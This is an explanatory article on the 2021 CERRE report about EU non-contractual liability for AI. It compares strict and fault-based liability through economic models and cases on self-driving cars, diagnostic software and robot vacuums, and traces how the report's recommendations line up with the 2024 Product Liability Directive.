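# The CERRE report on EU liability rules for artificial intelligence (2021)

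## What is the CERRE report, and what gaps in the law did it find?

In March 2021 the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, published a 72-page report on who should pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. In *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021) concluded that the EU should update its product liability law to deal with software and self-learning systems. They doubted that the EU needed a single liability regime for everyone who uses AI. They would consider strict liability for those users, which makes them pay for harm they cause even if they were careful, only in particular sectors or applications.

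The CERRE report covers non-contractual liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm whether or not the two parties have a contract. For example, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car may well need to claim against the carmaker despite having no contract with it. The report uses economic analysis to evaluate liability rules by the incentives they give people to prevent harm. It does not cover whether an AI system could be a legal person, or wider worries such as misinformation.

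### Origin and timing

Miriam Buiten teaches law and economics at the University of St. Gallen, Alexandre de Streel teaches European law at the University of Namur and was CERRE's academic co-director, and Martin Peitz is an economist at the University of Mannheim. CERRE's members are regulators, companies and universities, and two of them, Google and Vodafone Group, supported the project. According to the statement at the front of the report, the sponsors are not responsible for its contents, CERRE's rules required strict academic independence, and the authors speak only for themselves. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and the European Commission's departments for justice, digital policy and industry took part in discussions. CERRE's *Liability rules for the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists speakers from Vodafone, Google, BEUC, the Commission and the research team at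 the online launch on 18 March 2021.

By then the EU institutions were working on AI liability. In November 2019 an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reported to the Commission, the body that proposes EU laws. According to Legalbrief Today's *Experts brief EU on AI liabilities*, the group recommended strict liability for AI that carries a higher risk of harm and saw no need to give machines legal personality. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), one of the White Paper's aims was for people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by any other technology.

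The European Parliament went further on 20 October 2020. In a non-binding resolution drafted by German member Axel Voss, it asked the Commission to propose a law that would make operators, roughly those who run an AI system, strictly liable for high-risk AI and require them to carry insurance. Operators of all other AI would be liable only if they were at fault, but courts would presume that they were.

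The CERRE report was written to inform the European Commission's response, after the Commission had named the problem and consulted on the White Paper but before it had set out its options for liability. The report gave 21 April 2021 as the expected date for reform proposals. On that day the Commission proposed its AI Act, a law on the safety of AI systems, but on liability it only promised measures for 2022. A first list of liability options came on 30 June 2021, in the Commission's *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and circular economy*. The dedicated public consultation opened on 18 October, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults to adapt rules on compensation for defective products* (2021), and was to run for 12 weeks, to 10 January 2022, according to the Commission's *Commission collects views on making liability rules fit for the digital age* (2021). The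 report preceded the consultation by seven months and the draft laws of September 2022 by eighteen.

The authors reworked the report twice. In October 2022 they turned it into an academic discussion paper, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022), with the same three gaps and nearly the same recommendations. In 2021 they had written that harmonisation of operators' liability "may be limited" to sectors with EU safety rules, but in the discussion paper they recommended limiting it to those sectors. They dropped the case studies and still called the review of product liability law upcoming, although the Commission had published its proposal in late September. In *The law and economics of AI liability*, an article in the journal *Computer Law and Security Review*, Buiten, De Streel and Peitz (2023) evaluate the two proposals of 2022, one for a new Product Liability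 Directive and one for an AI Liability Directive.

### The law as it stood in 2021

A victim often has several routes to compensation. In an example from the European Commission, someone hurt in a traffic accident may sue the driver for careless driving, the producer because the car had a defect, and the car's owner simply because the car was involved. These claims rest on different kinds of liability, which differ mostly in what the victim has to prove.

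The claim against the driver is based on fault, which is the default in every member state. The claimant must prove that the driver failed to act as a reasonable person would (fault), that the claimant suffered a loss (damage), and that the failure led to the loss (causation). Courts expect more care from professionals. To prove causation, it is often enough to show that the defendant's conduct contributed to the loss.

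Because such proof can be hard to find, national laws sometimes help victims with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court assumes until the other side disproves it. For example, the owner of a building that causes damage may have to show that they took appropriate care, and parents may have to show that they could not have prevented what their child did. In 2021 Buiten and colleagues described this as a change to the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. Their 2022 text uses the more accurate term, burden of proof, which is the rule on which side must prove a disputed fact. The difference matters because they also recommend lowering the standard of proof, which helps a victim less than shifting the burden would.

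Under strict liability, the victim has to show only that the harm came from the risk in question, not that anyone was careless. It typically applies to nuclear plants, aircraft, motor vehicles and animals. The usual justification is that whoever creates a risk and profits from it should bear its costs. In return, the law often caps damages or restricts the kinds of loss covered, and it may require insurance. A victim who wants more than the cap must also bring a fault-based claim.

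The scope of strict liability varies by country. In France, the keeper of a thing, meaning the person who uses, controls and supervises it, is strictly liable if the thing played an active part in causing the damage. The keeper can avoid liability by proving an overwhelming outside event or the victim's own negligence. Germany has strict liability only in isolated cases, such as motor vehicles and pets. For other things, the keeper has safety duties, including monitoring the object and taking reasonable preventive steps, and the victim must prove a breach. A visitor injured by a household robot would therefore have a much stronger claim against its owner in France than in Germany. Even in France this is disputed, because some French scholars argue that nobody can be the keeper of an autonomous system that nobody controls.

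Claims against producers, by contrast, follow the same EU law in all member states. The 1985 Product Liability Directive makes producers liable without fault for damage caused by defective products, and it treats importers and firms that put their own brand on a product as producers too. A product is defective if it fails to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its presentation, its foreseeable use and the time when it went into circulation. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. The directive covers death, injury and damage to consumer property above €500, and the producer's liability ends ten years after the product went into circulation. Because the directive applies to tangible goods, it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. Buiten and colleagues note that some lawyers regard the regime as in effect fault-based, since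 a producer whose product has no defect pays nothing.

### How AI strains these rules

The 2019 Expert Group listed seven features of AI that create problems for liability law. Buiten and colleagues regroup them under complexity, opacity and autonomy, and are not very worried about complexity. A smart device combines hardware, software, data and a network connection, often from different firms, so its owner may be unable to tell which of them failed, for example when a connected smoke detector loses its connection and misses a fire. But existing law already handles cars, which also contain parts from many suppliers. Products that keep learning after they are sold pose a newer problem, because it is hard to call a wrong output a defect that the producer put there.

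Opacity means that even programmers struggle to explain how a given input led to a given output. Many scholars and policymakers had called for transparent algorithms as the remedy. The report questions who would benefit, since patients do not understand how their medicines work either, and courts rely on expert witnesses. It would help a court to know what data trained a system, how each input affected the result, or how the system performed across many cases. But for advanced systems, tracing the effect of each input may be impossible, and simplifying a system so that people can explain it may make it less accurate. The report concludes that liability rules have to work for opaque systems, because the law cannot rely on engineers to remove the opacity. This is one of the firmer steps in its argument.

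The CERRE report distinguishes two aspects of autonomy, unpredictability and automation. C-Path, a machine-learning program for detecting cancer, illustrates unpredictability. It found indicators of breast cancer that contradicted prevailing medical opinion, and this ability makes such a program valuable but also makes its errors hard to foresee. Automation refers to how little human supervision a system needs. More automation does not always make a system safer, because a system that needs a human supervisor is only as safe as the supervision. An automated control program was the proximate cause of the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, and the pilots' manual did not mention the program.

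In 2021 the CERRE report described applications with a high degree of autonomous decision-making as "still very rare". That had begun to change by September 2022, when the European Commission wrote that certain mobile robots were at an advanced stage of development or coming into use.

From these features the authors derive three gaps in the law.

- **Establishing fault.** An operator can hardly be careless about an action that nobody could have anticipated. A claimant would have to show that the operator failed to maintain or oversee the system, and it is uncertain, at least in some member states, whether merely switching it on could count as negligence. The difficulty is sharpest for software that advises people, since its whole purpose is to improve on their judgement.
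- **Proving causation.** With a band saw, an engineer can usually trace an injury back to a missing guard. With a learning system the line from design to harm may be untraceable, and a fault-based claim and a claim under the 1985 directive both depend on drawing it.
- **Dividing responsibility.** Autonomy moves control from the operator to the producer, but nobody has settled how far liability should move with it. If every harmful act counts as a defect, the producer pays for everything. If a well-functioning system may sometimes cause harm, someone has to say how often, and what remains for the owner, the user or the supplier of data to answer for.

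The report's findings on these gaps were forecasts, since hardly anyone had yet brought such claims. Even in September 2022, the European Commission wrote that these problems had not arisen in any court case, and that the AI systems with the features that cause them were mostly not yet on the market. But it identified the same difficulties of proof as the report.

### Three cases

The authors use automated vehicles, medical software and a household robot as test cases for the gaps. Vehicles are the most heavily regulated of the three. EU rules from 2019 distinguish cars whose drivers must sometimes take over from fully automated ones, and they require devices that record crash data. The authorities that approve new models can demand access to the software. National law still determines who is liable, but insurance is compulsory, with minimum cover for injuries of €1 million per victim or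 €5 million per claim, so an insurer will usually pay an injured pedestrian.

It remains open whether the driver's side or the producer should ultimately bear the cost. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2018, the driver was playing a game on his phone when he should have been monitoring the car, and drivers in general tend to rely too much on such systems. Buiten and colleagues devote most of this case to safety and insurance law, and it illustrates their preference for sector-by-sector rules better than it does a gap in the law.

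Clinical decision software, which suggests a diagnosis or a drug to a doctor, is a stronger example. Doctors regularly miss cancer but rarely see it where there is none, while the software rarely misses cancer but flags many healthy cells. Together they do better than either alone, provided that the doctor takes the time to check what the software flags. A doctor who skips this check or overrides a correct warning may face a claim that would never have arisen without the software. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation may also be liable. The legally safest choice may therefore be not to use a good tool. To remove this asymmetry, the CERRE report suggests that a doctor who relied on a certified and widely used tool should not be at fault if its error was not obvious.

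Under such a rule, the injured patient would have to seek compensation from a hospital or a producer instead, and opacity makes it difficult to prove a case against them. The authors therefore thought it prudent to reverse the burden of proof on fault, causation or both in healthcare, a suggestion missing from the 2022 paper. They cite no evidence that doctors avoid good tools for fear of liability. Their argument is about incentives, and its strength depends on how courts would treat a doctor who ignored the software.

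The household case is based on a news story about a house in the United States that burned down in 2019 after a robot vacuum cleaner clung to a floor heater and caught fire. The robot may have been defective because it failed to avoid the heater, or the owner may have misused it by running it while the heater was on. The second explanation raises the question of whether running it near a wall radiator would also be careless.

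The manual for the Roomba, a popular robot vacuum cleaner, includes an instruction to supervise small children and pets while it cleans, and the authors would call an owner who ignored it negligent. Yet firms sell these robots as a way to save time, so buyers can reasonably expect them to work unsupervised. It can also be hard to prove what caused an accident, because the robot may show no visible malfunction and the cause could lie in its original programming, in what it learned later or in the room itself. Such accidents appear to be rare, as the authors acknowledge, and ordinary vacuum cleaners also injure people. Even so, a court cannot determine from the concept of defect or the owner's duty of care how often such a robot may fail before its producer is liable.

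## When does strict liability work better than fault-based liability for AI?

Buiten and colleagues ask which rule would lead the people who make and use AI to take an efficient level of care. Each further precaution tends to cost more and achieve less than the one before, so extra care stops being efficient once another euro spent on testing or supervision prevents less than a euro of harm. They conclude that strict liability is more practical for rare failures that hurt many people at once. For other risks, they see advantages on both sides.

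### Why bargaining cannot replace liability

According to the Coase theorem, if people could bargain at no cost, they would agree on the efficient precautions whoever the law made liable, and the liability rule would determine only who pays. For example, if the maker of a self-driving car owed nothing for accidents, a bystander would pay it to make the car safer, as long as the extra safety was worth more to the bystander than it cost. If the carmaker were strictly liable, it would make the same improvements to avoid paying damages.

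Actual bystanders cannot bargain like this because there are too many of them and they know far less about the car than its maker does. Without liability, the carmaker would therefore probably take too little care. It would still take some, because certain buyers would avoid a car with a reputation for running over dogs, and employees and investors may not want to be associated with a dangerous firm. The CERRE report cites the history of the tobacco industry as a reason not to rely on such pressure. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022), a law and economics article on the same EU debate, starts from the same premise.

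Liability gives firms too little incentive to prevent harm if some victims don't seek compensation. If each victim suffers harm of 100 and only 60% of them claim, a firm that pays every claimant 100 bears 60% of the harm it causes. To correct this, courts would have to award each claimant about 167 (100 divided by 0.6), which is more than the claimant lost.

### A model of the two rules

Let X be the harm from an accident, p0 the actual probability of the accident, and p* the probability if the firm took efficient care. Under strict liability, the firm pays X after every accident. Under the report's version of fault-based liability, it pays ((p0 − p*)/p0) × X, the share of the harm that corresponds to the excess risk.

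In the report's example, an accident causes €1 million in harm (X), and its probability is 5% without proper care (p0) and 1% with it (p*). One in five accidents at the higher risk would have happened even with proper care, so the firm pays four-fifths of the harm, or €800,000.

The firm bases its decisions on the payment it expects before it knows whether an accident will happen. Under strict liability, this is 5% of €1 million, or €50,000, and it falls to €10,000 if the firm cuts the risk to 1%. Under the fault rule, it is 5% of €800,000, or €40,000, and it falls to zero because no excess risk remains. The firm saves €40,000 in both cases, which equals the expected harm that the extra care prevents, so under either rule it will take the extra care if this costs less than €40,000. More generally, the two expected payments differ by p* × X. The firm cannot change that amount, so the difference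 does not affect how careful it is. It does affect profit, since a careful firm still expects to pay €10,000 under strict liability and nothing under the fault rule.

Courts do not usually divide damages in this way. Once a court accepts that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the harm, it ordinarily awards the full loss. Buiten and colleagues themselves note that victims receive full damages where fault is directly observable. Their fault rule is a theoretical variant for cases in which nobody can tell whether a particular accident would have happened anyway. Adding ordinary negligence to their example shows the difference:

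| Rule | Award after an accident at 5% risk | Expected payment at 5% risk | Expected payment at 1% risk | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €1,000,000 | €50,000 | €10,000 | €40,000 |
| The authors' fault rule | €800,000 | €40,000 | €0 | €40,000 |
| Ordinary negligence | €1,000,000 | €50,000 | €0 | €50,000 |

Under ordinary negligence, a small difference in risk can cause a large jump in liability. A firm with a risk of 1.1% would expect to pay €11,000, while a firm with a risk of 1% would pay nothing. A firm that is unsure where a court will draw the line may therefore spend too much on reducing its risk. Under the report's rule, the firm at 1.1% would expect to pay only €1,000. The report's result that fault and strict liability produce equal care applies to ordinary negligence only if courts set the standard correctly and firms know what it is.

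### What a court would have to know

To apply the CERRE report's fault rule, a court needs to know both p0 and p*, whereas strict liability requires only X. Suppose a court cannot measure a firm's actual risk, p0, and assumes 5% for every firm. It then awards €800,000 after every accident, however careful the firm was. Cutting the risk from 5% to 1% saves the firm €32,000 in expected damages, compared with €40,000 under strict liability. The firm would therefore lose money on a precaution that costs between those two amounts, even though the precaution is worthwhile.

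How serious this is depends on the kind of accident. Some risks are idiosyncratic, meaning that they affect people independently of one another. If a firm sells 10,000 robots, each with a 5% risk of an accident, there will be about 500 accidents. If the efficient number is 100, the excess is easy to see. Buiten and colleagues suggest that such a firm could pay into a pool according to how far its accidents exceed the efficient number.

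Some risks are highly correlated. The CERRE report gives the example of a personal data breach that an AI security system should have prevented. Such breaches are rare but affect everyone at once, so a court has only one event to consider and can't estimate the risk from how often they happen. The report calls this a high-risk environment and favours strict liability there for practical reasons.

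This argument is sound, but it covers fewer cases than the CERRE report implies when it describes many AI risks as being of this kind. Copies of the same software share the same flaws, so one faulty update could disable a whole fleet of cars. But a missed tumour or a fire started by a robot vacuum cleaner is usually a separate event, and someone could count these failures if the producer has to disclose them.

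The CERRE report observes that fault-based liability cannot make users more careful if they have no control over the AI system. Strict liability cannot do so either, and can only affect whether they use a system at all and which one they buy.

### How much AI people use, and how careful victims are

Strict liability gives a careful firm a reason to limit its activity level, because the firm must pay even for harm that proper care does not prevent. Suppose the firm would earn €6,000 from putting one more system into use, and the system would cause €10,000 of expected harm despite proper care. Under fault-based liability, the firm would not have to pay for that harm, so it would go ahead and leave society €4,000 worse off. Strict liability would make the firm pay, so it would not put the system into use. Buiten and colleagues use this argument to explain why most countries make drivers strictly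 liable.

But suppose the same system also brought other people €8,000 of benefits for which the firm could not charge. Society would then gain €4,000 from it, and strict liability would still stop the firm. The CERRE report treats this as a serious concern because AI is likely to have many such benefits, including safer roads and advances that other fields can use. It adds that strict liability strengthens the case for public support of innovation. It also quotes the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, who objects that shielding firms from liability to promote innovation amounts to subsidising dangerous activities.

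Whether strict liability works better for AI depends largely on which rule applies to the alternative. If a hospital were strictly liable for errors by diagnostic software but liable only for fault when its doctors erred, it might avoid the software even if the software made fewer mistakes. If the hospital were strictly liable for both, the safer method would also be cheaper, which would encourage the hospital to adopt it.

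Victims can often prevent accidents too. A pedestrian who knows that the carmaker will pay for any injury has less financial reason to look before crossing. Economists call this double moral hazard, and Buiten and colleagues count it against strict liability. The law can limit this problem by reducing or refusing compensation for careless victims. Li and colleagues point out that strict liability with such a defence can lead both sides to take proper care.

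Some risk remains even when everyone is careful, and only those who bear it have a reason to reduce their activity. Injurers bear this risk under strict liability, and victims bear it under fault-based liability. Li and colleagues conclude that no liability rule can make both sides choose the right level of activity, so lawmakers have to decide whose activity matters more.

Li and colleagues would therefore make developers strictly liable, because developers know most about the risks and, as businesses, can usually bear losses or spread them through prices. The CERRE model leaves out this second reason because it assumes that firms care only about average costs. Under Li and colleagues' proposal, people who put a system to use would be liable only for fault, unless the activity was extremely dangerous and they had substantial control over it. Like Buiten and colleagues, Li and colleagues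 want lawmakers to settle this sector by sector. But whatever the application, they would impose strict liability on backend operators, which are firms that supply a continuing service such as navigation data for a self-driving car.

Li and colleagues would limit developers' strict liability to risks that were predictable given the state of the art. They argue that liability for unpredictable risks would mostly discourage useful work. But a court would then have to decide what a developer could have predicted, which brings back some of the inquiry that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

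### Does liability slow innovation?

Buiten and colleagues argue that liability can also encourage innovation, because firms that must pay for harm may develop safer designs and win users' trust. They support this with an early draft of a study of medical implants, but its main finding suggests that liability can discourage innovation.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had the money to pay. Patients with silicone breast implants sued silicone suppliers. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the implant market.

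Galasso and Luo compared US patent applications for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to isolate the effect on other implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, who had better access to other suppliers. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any gains in safety. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or producing implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

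In their review of earlier research, Galasso and Luo describe evidence that liability can encourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large US firms that spent more on liability insurance also did more research and development. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability. These findings give some support to the claim in the CERRE report, but the main result of the study it cites does not.

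Closer support came later from Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), which tracked 45 leading medical-device firms from 1995 to 2020. Major lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. During them, defendants were about 40% less likely to seek approval for new devices in the affected category, but applications recovered soon after the case ended. Applications in other categories did not fall, and the firms did not patent less. The devices they introduced during and after litigation were also safer than earlier ones.

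All of this evidence is American, most of it concerns medicine, and none of it compares strict with fault-based liability. But it suggests that the effect depends on who bears the liability. The implant makers lost their supply of materials because the risk fell on suppliers for whom implants were a small part of the business. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the same could happen, since the harm is hard to predict and many innovators are small enough to go bankrupt. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to many industries might, like DuPont, decide that medical start-ups are not worth the risk.

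### Insurance

Strict liability only works if the firm can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the firm in the first example has assets of €300,000, so that is the most it can lose in an accident. Cutting the risk from 5% to 1% then saves the firm an expected €12,000, although it prevents €40,000 of expected harm. This weakens the case for strict liability where the report finds it strongest, in rare failures that hurt many people at once, because the damages from those failures are the most likely to exceed a firm's assets.

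Buiten and colleagues say very little about compulsory insurance, which the European Parliament wanted for high-risk AI. They accept that it would help where start-ups cannot pay, but warn that it would weaken firms' incentive to prevent harm and so prove "rather costly". They do not discuss how an insurer might preserve that incentive.

Insurers have two standard ways of doing so. The first is to charge according to risk. If an insurer, ignoring its own costs and profit, charged the firm €50,000 at a 5% risk and €10,000 at 1%, the firm would again save €40,000 by taking care. Compulsory insurance would then improve on strict liability alone, because even a firm with few assets would pay the full cost of its risk. The second way is a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. This gives a weaker incentive. If every firm paid the same premium and had a €100,000 deductible,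 the same reduction in risk would save the firm only €4,000 on average.

To set risk-based premiums, an insurer must estimate p0, which courts don't know. An insurer has some advantages over a court, since it can inspect a system before covering it, can compare many clients, and loses money if its estimate is wrong. But for rare, correlated failures, it has few past claims to learn from, and a single flaw may bring claims from many clients at once. Li and colleagues call the case for compulsory insurance of relatively new risks "open to debate".

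### When several parties can prevent the harm

An AI product often depends on several firms. The general principle is to place liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but how well this works depends on how the firms' precautions combine.

Suppose first that their care is substitutable, so that precautions by either of two firms are enough. In the earlier example, care cuts the risk from 5% to 1%. If the precautions cost €30,000, they are worth taking, since they prevent €40,000 of expected harm. But if the firms split any damages equally, each would save only €20,000 by acting, so neither would act. Buiten and colleagues would hold liable the firm that can prevent the harm at lower cost. If a court cannot identify that firm, they would name one type of firm in advance and let it pass the liability on by contract. Passing it on is plausible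 between a manufacturer and its suppliers, who already divide the costs of defective components by contract. It would not work with bystanders, for the same reasons that bargaining with them fails.

Liability is harder to divide when two firms' precautions are complementary, meaning that both are needed to reduce the risk. A self-driving car needs both reliable sensors and sound software, and a failure in either can cause a crash. In the Boeing 737 Max accidents, a faulty sensor reading triggered the control program. In the report's example, the risk of a €1 million loss is 5% if either firm is careless and 3% if both are careful, so joint care prevents €20,000 of expected harm. If the firms share damages equally, each saves only €10,000 when both take care. Suppose care costs one firm €12,000 and the other €5,000. Both should take care, since the total cost of €17,000 is less than €20,000,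 but the first firm will refuse because it would spend more than it saves. A court could correct this by giving that firm a larger share of the damages, but only if it knew what each firm's precautions cost.

The CERRE report, drawing on work by Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat, proposes charging each firm for all of the excess risk. After an accident, each pays two-fifths of the harm, or €400,000. A careless firm then expects to pay €20,000, which falls to zero if both firms are careful, so each firm's saving equals the full benefit of joint care. The total of €800,000 is still less than the victims' loss.

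That last result depends on the numbers. If care by both firms cut the risk to 1%, as in the earlier example, each would owe €800,000, and together they would pay €1.6 million for €1 million of harm. Compensating victims may therefore not be enough, because one sum divided between two firms cannot always give each the full incentive to take care. Making the firms pay more than the loss would mean punitive damages, which is a large step for rules meant to compensate victims.

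The CERRE report overstates the problem with equal liability shares in one case. It argues in a footnote, which Buiten and colleagues repeat in their 2022 paper, that equal shares lead to too little care even when two identical firms each choose how much to spend and only the lower amount affects the risk. The calculation compares the benefit of more care with one firm's spending, although both firms must spend. With both firms' costs included, equal shares do support the efficient level of care, provided that each firm trusts the other to match it. Equal shares do lead to too little care when one firm's extra care reduces the risk somewhat by itself, because that firm pays for all of the extra care but gets only half of the savings from reduced harm.

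The €400,000 rule does not solve the separate problem of trust. A firm that expects its partner to be careless gains nothing from being careful, since the risk stays at 5% either way. The CERRE report suggests that firms should be able to prove their care in court, and that any firm that cannot should bear full liability. For AI, this would give suppliers a strong reason to keep records of their testing.

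Li and colleagues reach a compatible view without using the model. They criticise EU documents for looking for one appropriate party to bear the risk, when everyone who influences the risk needs an incentive to reduce it. They leave open whether the parties should be liable separately or jointly, and the CERRE report's examples show how much that choice matters.

### Certification and small firms

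Liability does little to deter a firm that expects to leave the market before an accident happens, or one that cannot pay damages. Buiten and colleagues therefore see a role for certifying some AI before sale, for example in healthcare. They would still allow claims against a certified firm, because the firm usually knows more about its product than the certifier does, and an exemption would reward it for hiding problems.

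American law instead limits liability for some medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval under the strictest procedure takes precedence over state liability law, and Galasso and Luo found that litigation over those devices then dropped. They also found that public access to reports of device failures affects how likely litigation is. This supports the concern in the CERRE report, because a producer that conceals a problem may avoid both regulatory scrutiny and victims' claims.

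Certification burdens small firms more than liability does, because much of its cost is fixed. A procedure that costs €500,000 adds €500 per unit for a firm that sells 1,000 units, and €5 for a firm that sells 100,000. Expected damages grow with sales, so they are roughly the same per unit for both firms. The comparison is imperfect, since a large firm may have more data with which to make its system safer, and a single judgment can ruin a small one. Still, the CERRE report sees little reason to exempt small firms from liability rules. If governments want to help entrants, the report favours subsidising certification over paying small firms' damages, because paying the damages would weaken those firms' incentive to take care.

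## How did the report want product liability to change, and what did the EU adopt?

Buiten and colleagues want producers to bear more of the liability for AI because AI moves control from users to producers. Someone pushing an ordinary lawnmower decides where it goes and when to stop, while the owner of a robot mower decides little more than when to switch it on. Accidents with the robot mower depend less on the owner's care and more on the producer's design and testing, so a rule meant to prevent them should put more pressure on the producer.

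In a 2024 article of her own, Buiten pointed out that a system that makes its own decisions can surprise its producer as well as its user, so producers do not gain all the control that users lose. She would still hold producers liable, because liability gives them a reason to test more before sale and to supply upgrades afterwards. Users would be liable for how they monitor and use the system.

The 2021 report recommended that the EU revise the 1985 Product Liability Directive while preserving its balance, under which producers are liable without fault but only within set limits. The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Its recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts without binding them, are in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The report and the new directive overlap considerably, but this is not evidence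 that the report influenced the directive, because the Commission's Expert Group and the European Parliament had already called for a review of the same concepts. The directive does not mention the report.

### Software as a product: matched

Under the 1985 directive, a program sold on a DVD was a product, but it was unclear whether a downloaded copy was. Buiten and colleagues saw no reason for the difference. An insulin app that calculates the wrong dose is equally dangerous however it reached the patient's phone. The report recommended making clear that software is a product.

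The product liability directive that the EU adopted covers software. According to the recitals, this includes AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet by subscription. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software.

The report also warned that products and services were becoming hard to tell apart. For example, people who once bought CDs now subscribe to Spotify. The European Union's directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a digital service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the producer controls its integration or supply. The directive does not count information as a product, so a reader harmed by bad advice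 in an e-book has no claim under it. Courts will have to decide how far this exclusion applies when an AI system gives the advice, for example by recommending the wrong drug.

### Producers and their suppliers: partly matched

The report suggested clarifying when each firm behind an AI product counts as a producer. It stressed the role of data suppliers, because an AI system's abilities depend heavily on its training data. It added that any new category, such as the "backend operator" in the Parliament's 2020 resolution, would need a precise definition.

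The directive that the EU adopted treats software developers as manufacturers, its term for producers, and makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product. It has no category for backend operators, but a firm that supplies traffic data to a navigation system can be liable as the maker of a component. A firm also becomes a producer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original producer's control and then supplies it. This could include a company that retrains another firm's AI model for a riskier purpose.

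Under the directive, an injured person can claim the whole loss from any liable firm without working out each firm's share. The firms then divide the loss among themselves under national law. The directive does not specify how to divide it so that each firm takes complementary care, meaning precautions that work only if every firm takes them. It allows a small software supplier and the maker of the finished product to agree that the maker will not reclaim damages from the supplier.

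It remains unclear whether the directive covers companies that supply training data. The directive does not list data among products, but a component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible". A company that sold a flawed set of medical images to a software developer might count as the maker of a component, or it might have supplied only information.

### Updates and learning after sale: matched

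Under the 1985 directive, a producer is not liable for a defect that arises after the product goes into circulation, because the producer no longer controls it. Buiten and colleagues noted that this reasoning fails for products that rely on the producer's updates or keep learning in use. They raised the option of making producers liable for failing to supply safety updates. They wanted a clear rule on how long this duty would last, and they thought a user's failure to install an update should weigh against holding the producer liable.

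The European Union adopted this approach. A producer who still controls a product after sale remains liable for defects caused by its software, by updates or by a lack of updates needed for safety. The ability to supply updates is enough to count as control. If the injured person negligently failed to install an update, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety.

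The time limit is less clear than the report recommended. Claims normally expire after ten years, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly, but the directive does not set how long a producer must supply updates. Its recitals state that it creates no duty to update. A producer that shuts down its update system might therefore argue that it no longer controls the product, although other EU laws may require it to keep the product safe.

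The report discussed a more cautious option, "freezing" AI products before sale so that they could not learn afterwards, but warned that this would also lose the benefits of learning. The directive allows products to keep learning. According to its recitals, a system that changes substantially through learning counts as newly supplied when the change happens, which also restarts the ten-year period.

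### The meaning of defect: partly matched

A self-driving car that works as designed will still sometimes hit someone. The producer's liability depends on whether such a car counts as defective.

The simplest approach would be to treat every injury caused by a fully autonomous system as proof of a defect. The producer designs the learning process, is best placed to judge whether the product is safe enough to sell, and earns the profit. Such a rule would also encourage producers to tell users which situations the system cannot handle on its own.

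Buiten and colleagues reject making producers pay for all of the harm their AI products cause, partly because other people receive many of the benefits. They expect that producers would stop marketing products as fully autonomous and write long manuals about when to supervise them. If producers held products back until they were nearly perfect, the delay could do more harm than accepting some failures. The owners and users of AI, who also benefit from it and impose risks on others, would bear too little of the responsibility.

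Another option comes from American law, which separates manufacturing defects from design defects. A badly fitted brake on one car is a manufacturing defect, while brakes that are too weak on every car of a model are a design defect. The EU could keep strict liability for manufacturing defects but merely presume fault for design defects. But flaws in AI mostly lie in the design, since every copy of a program is the same. The report therefore objects that people harmed by AI would have less protection than people harmed by other products.

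The report suggests judging all the systems that run the same algorithm together. A court would ask whether cars running the same software hit pedestrians too often, rather than whether one car should have stopped for one pedestrian.

Buiten and colleagues doubt that a careful human in the same situation is a useful benchmark, partly because people expect AI to do better than humans. A programmer also decides in advance for the whole fleet, whereas a driver decides on the spot. AI also makes different mistakes from humans. A self-driving car may fail to notice a white truck against a bright sky, which a human driver would easily see, and still have far fewer accidents overall.

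The result also depends on which failures a court counts. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but its cars sometimes drive into closed roadworks, and one of them hits a road worker there.

The software would probably pass if the court counted all injuries, but it might not if the court counted only failures at road closures. A broad category can hide a specific fault that the producer could have fixed, but the narrower the category, the closer the court comes to judging the individual accident again.

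The court also has less data when the category is narrow or when an update has changed the algorithm. Suppose a new version causes one injury per million miles on average and has driven two million miles. The expected number of injuries is two, but the chance of none is about one in seven, as is the chance of four or more, so the court could easily mistake a safe version for a dangerous one.

The report cites Gerhard Wagner's warning that this test could make every algorithm on the market defective except the safest. If three carmakers' systems cause two, three and four injuries per ten million miles, and the safest sets the standard, the other two are defective even if both are much safer than human drivers. Their producers would have to pay for every injury their systems cause and might withdraw, leaving the market to the safest producer.

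A fixed limit on the failure rate would avoid this, but the report does not propose one and suggests only that regulatory safety standards could help. A fixed limit would also create the same jump in liability as ordinary negligence, since liability for a fleet just over the limit would cover every injury.

In 2024 Buiten proposed basing the test on who controls a risk and who knows about it. She would make producers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, because consumers cannot easily prevent them. For design defects, she prefers the risk-utility test used by American courts, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at a justifiable cost. Users would bear risks that they know about and can easily avoid, such as driving on worn tyres. But producers would be liable for predictable misuse that they could have prevented at low cost, such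 as a driver not watching the road.

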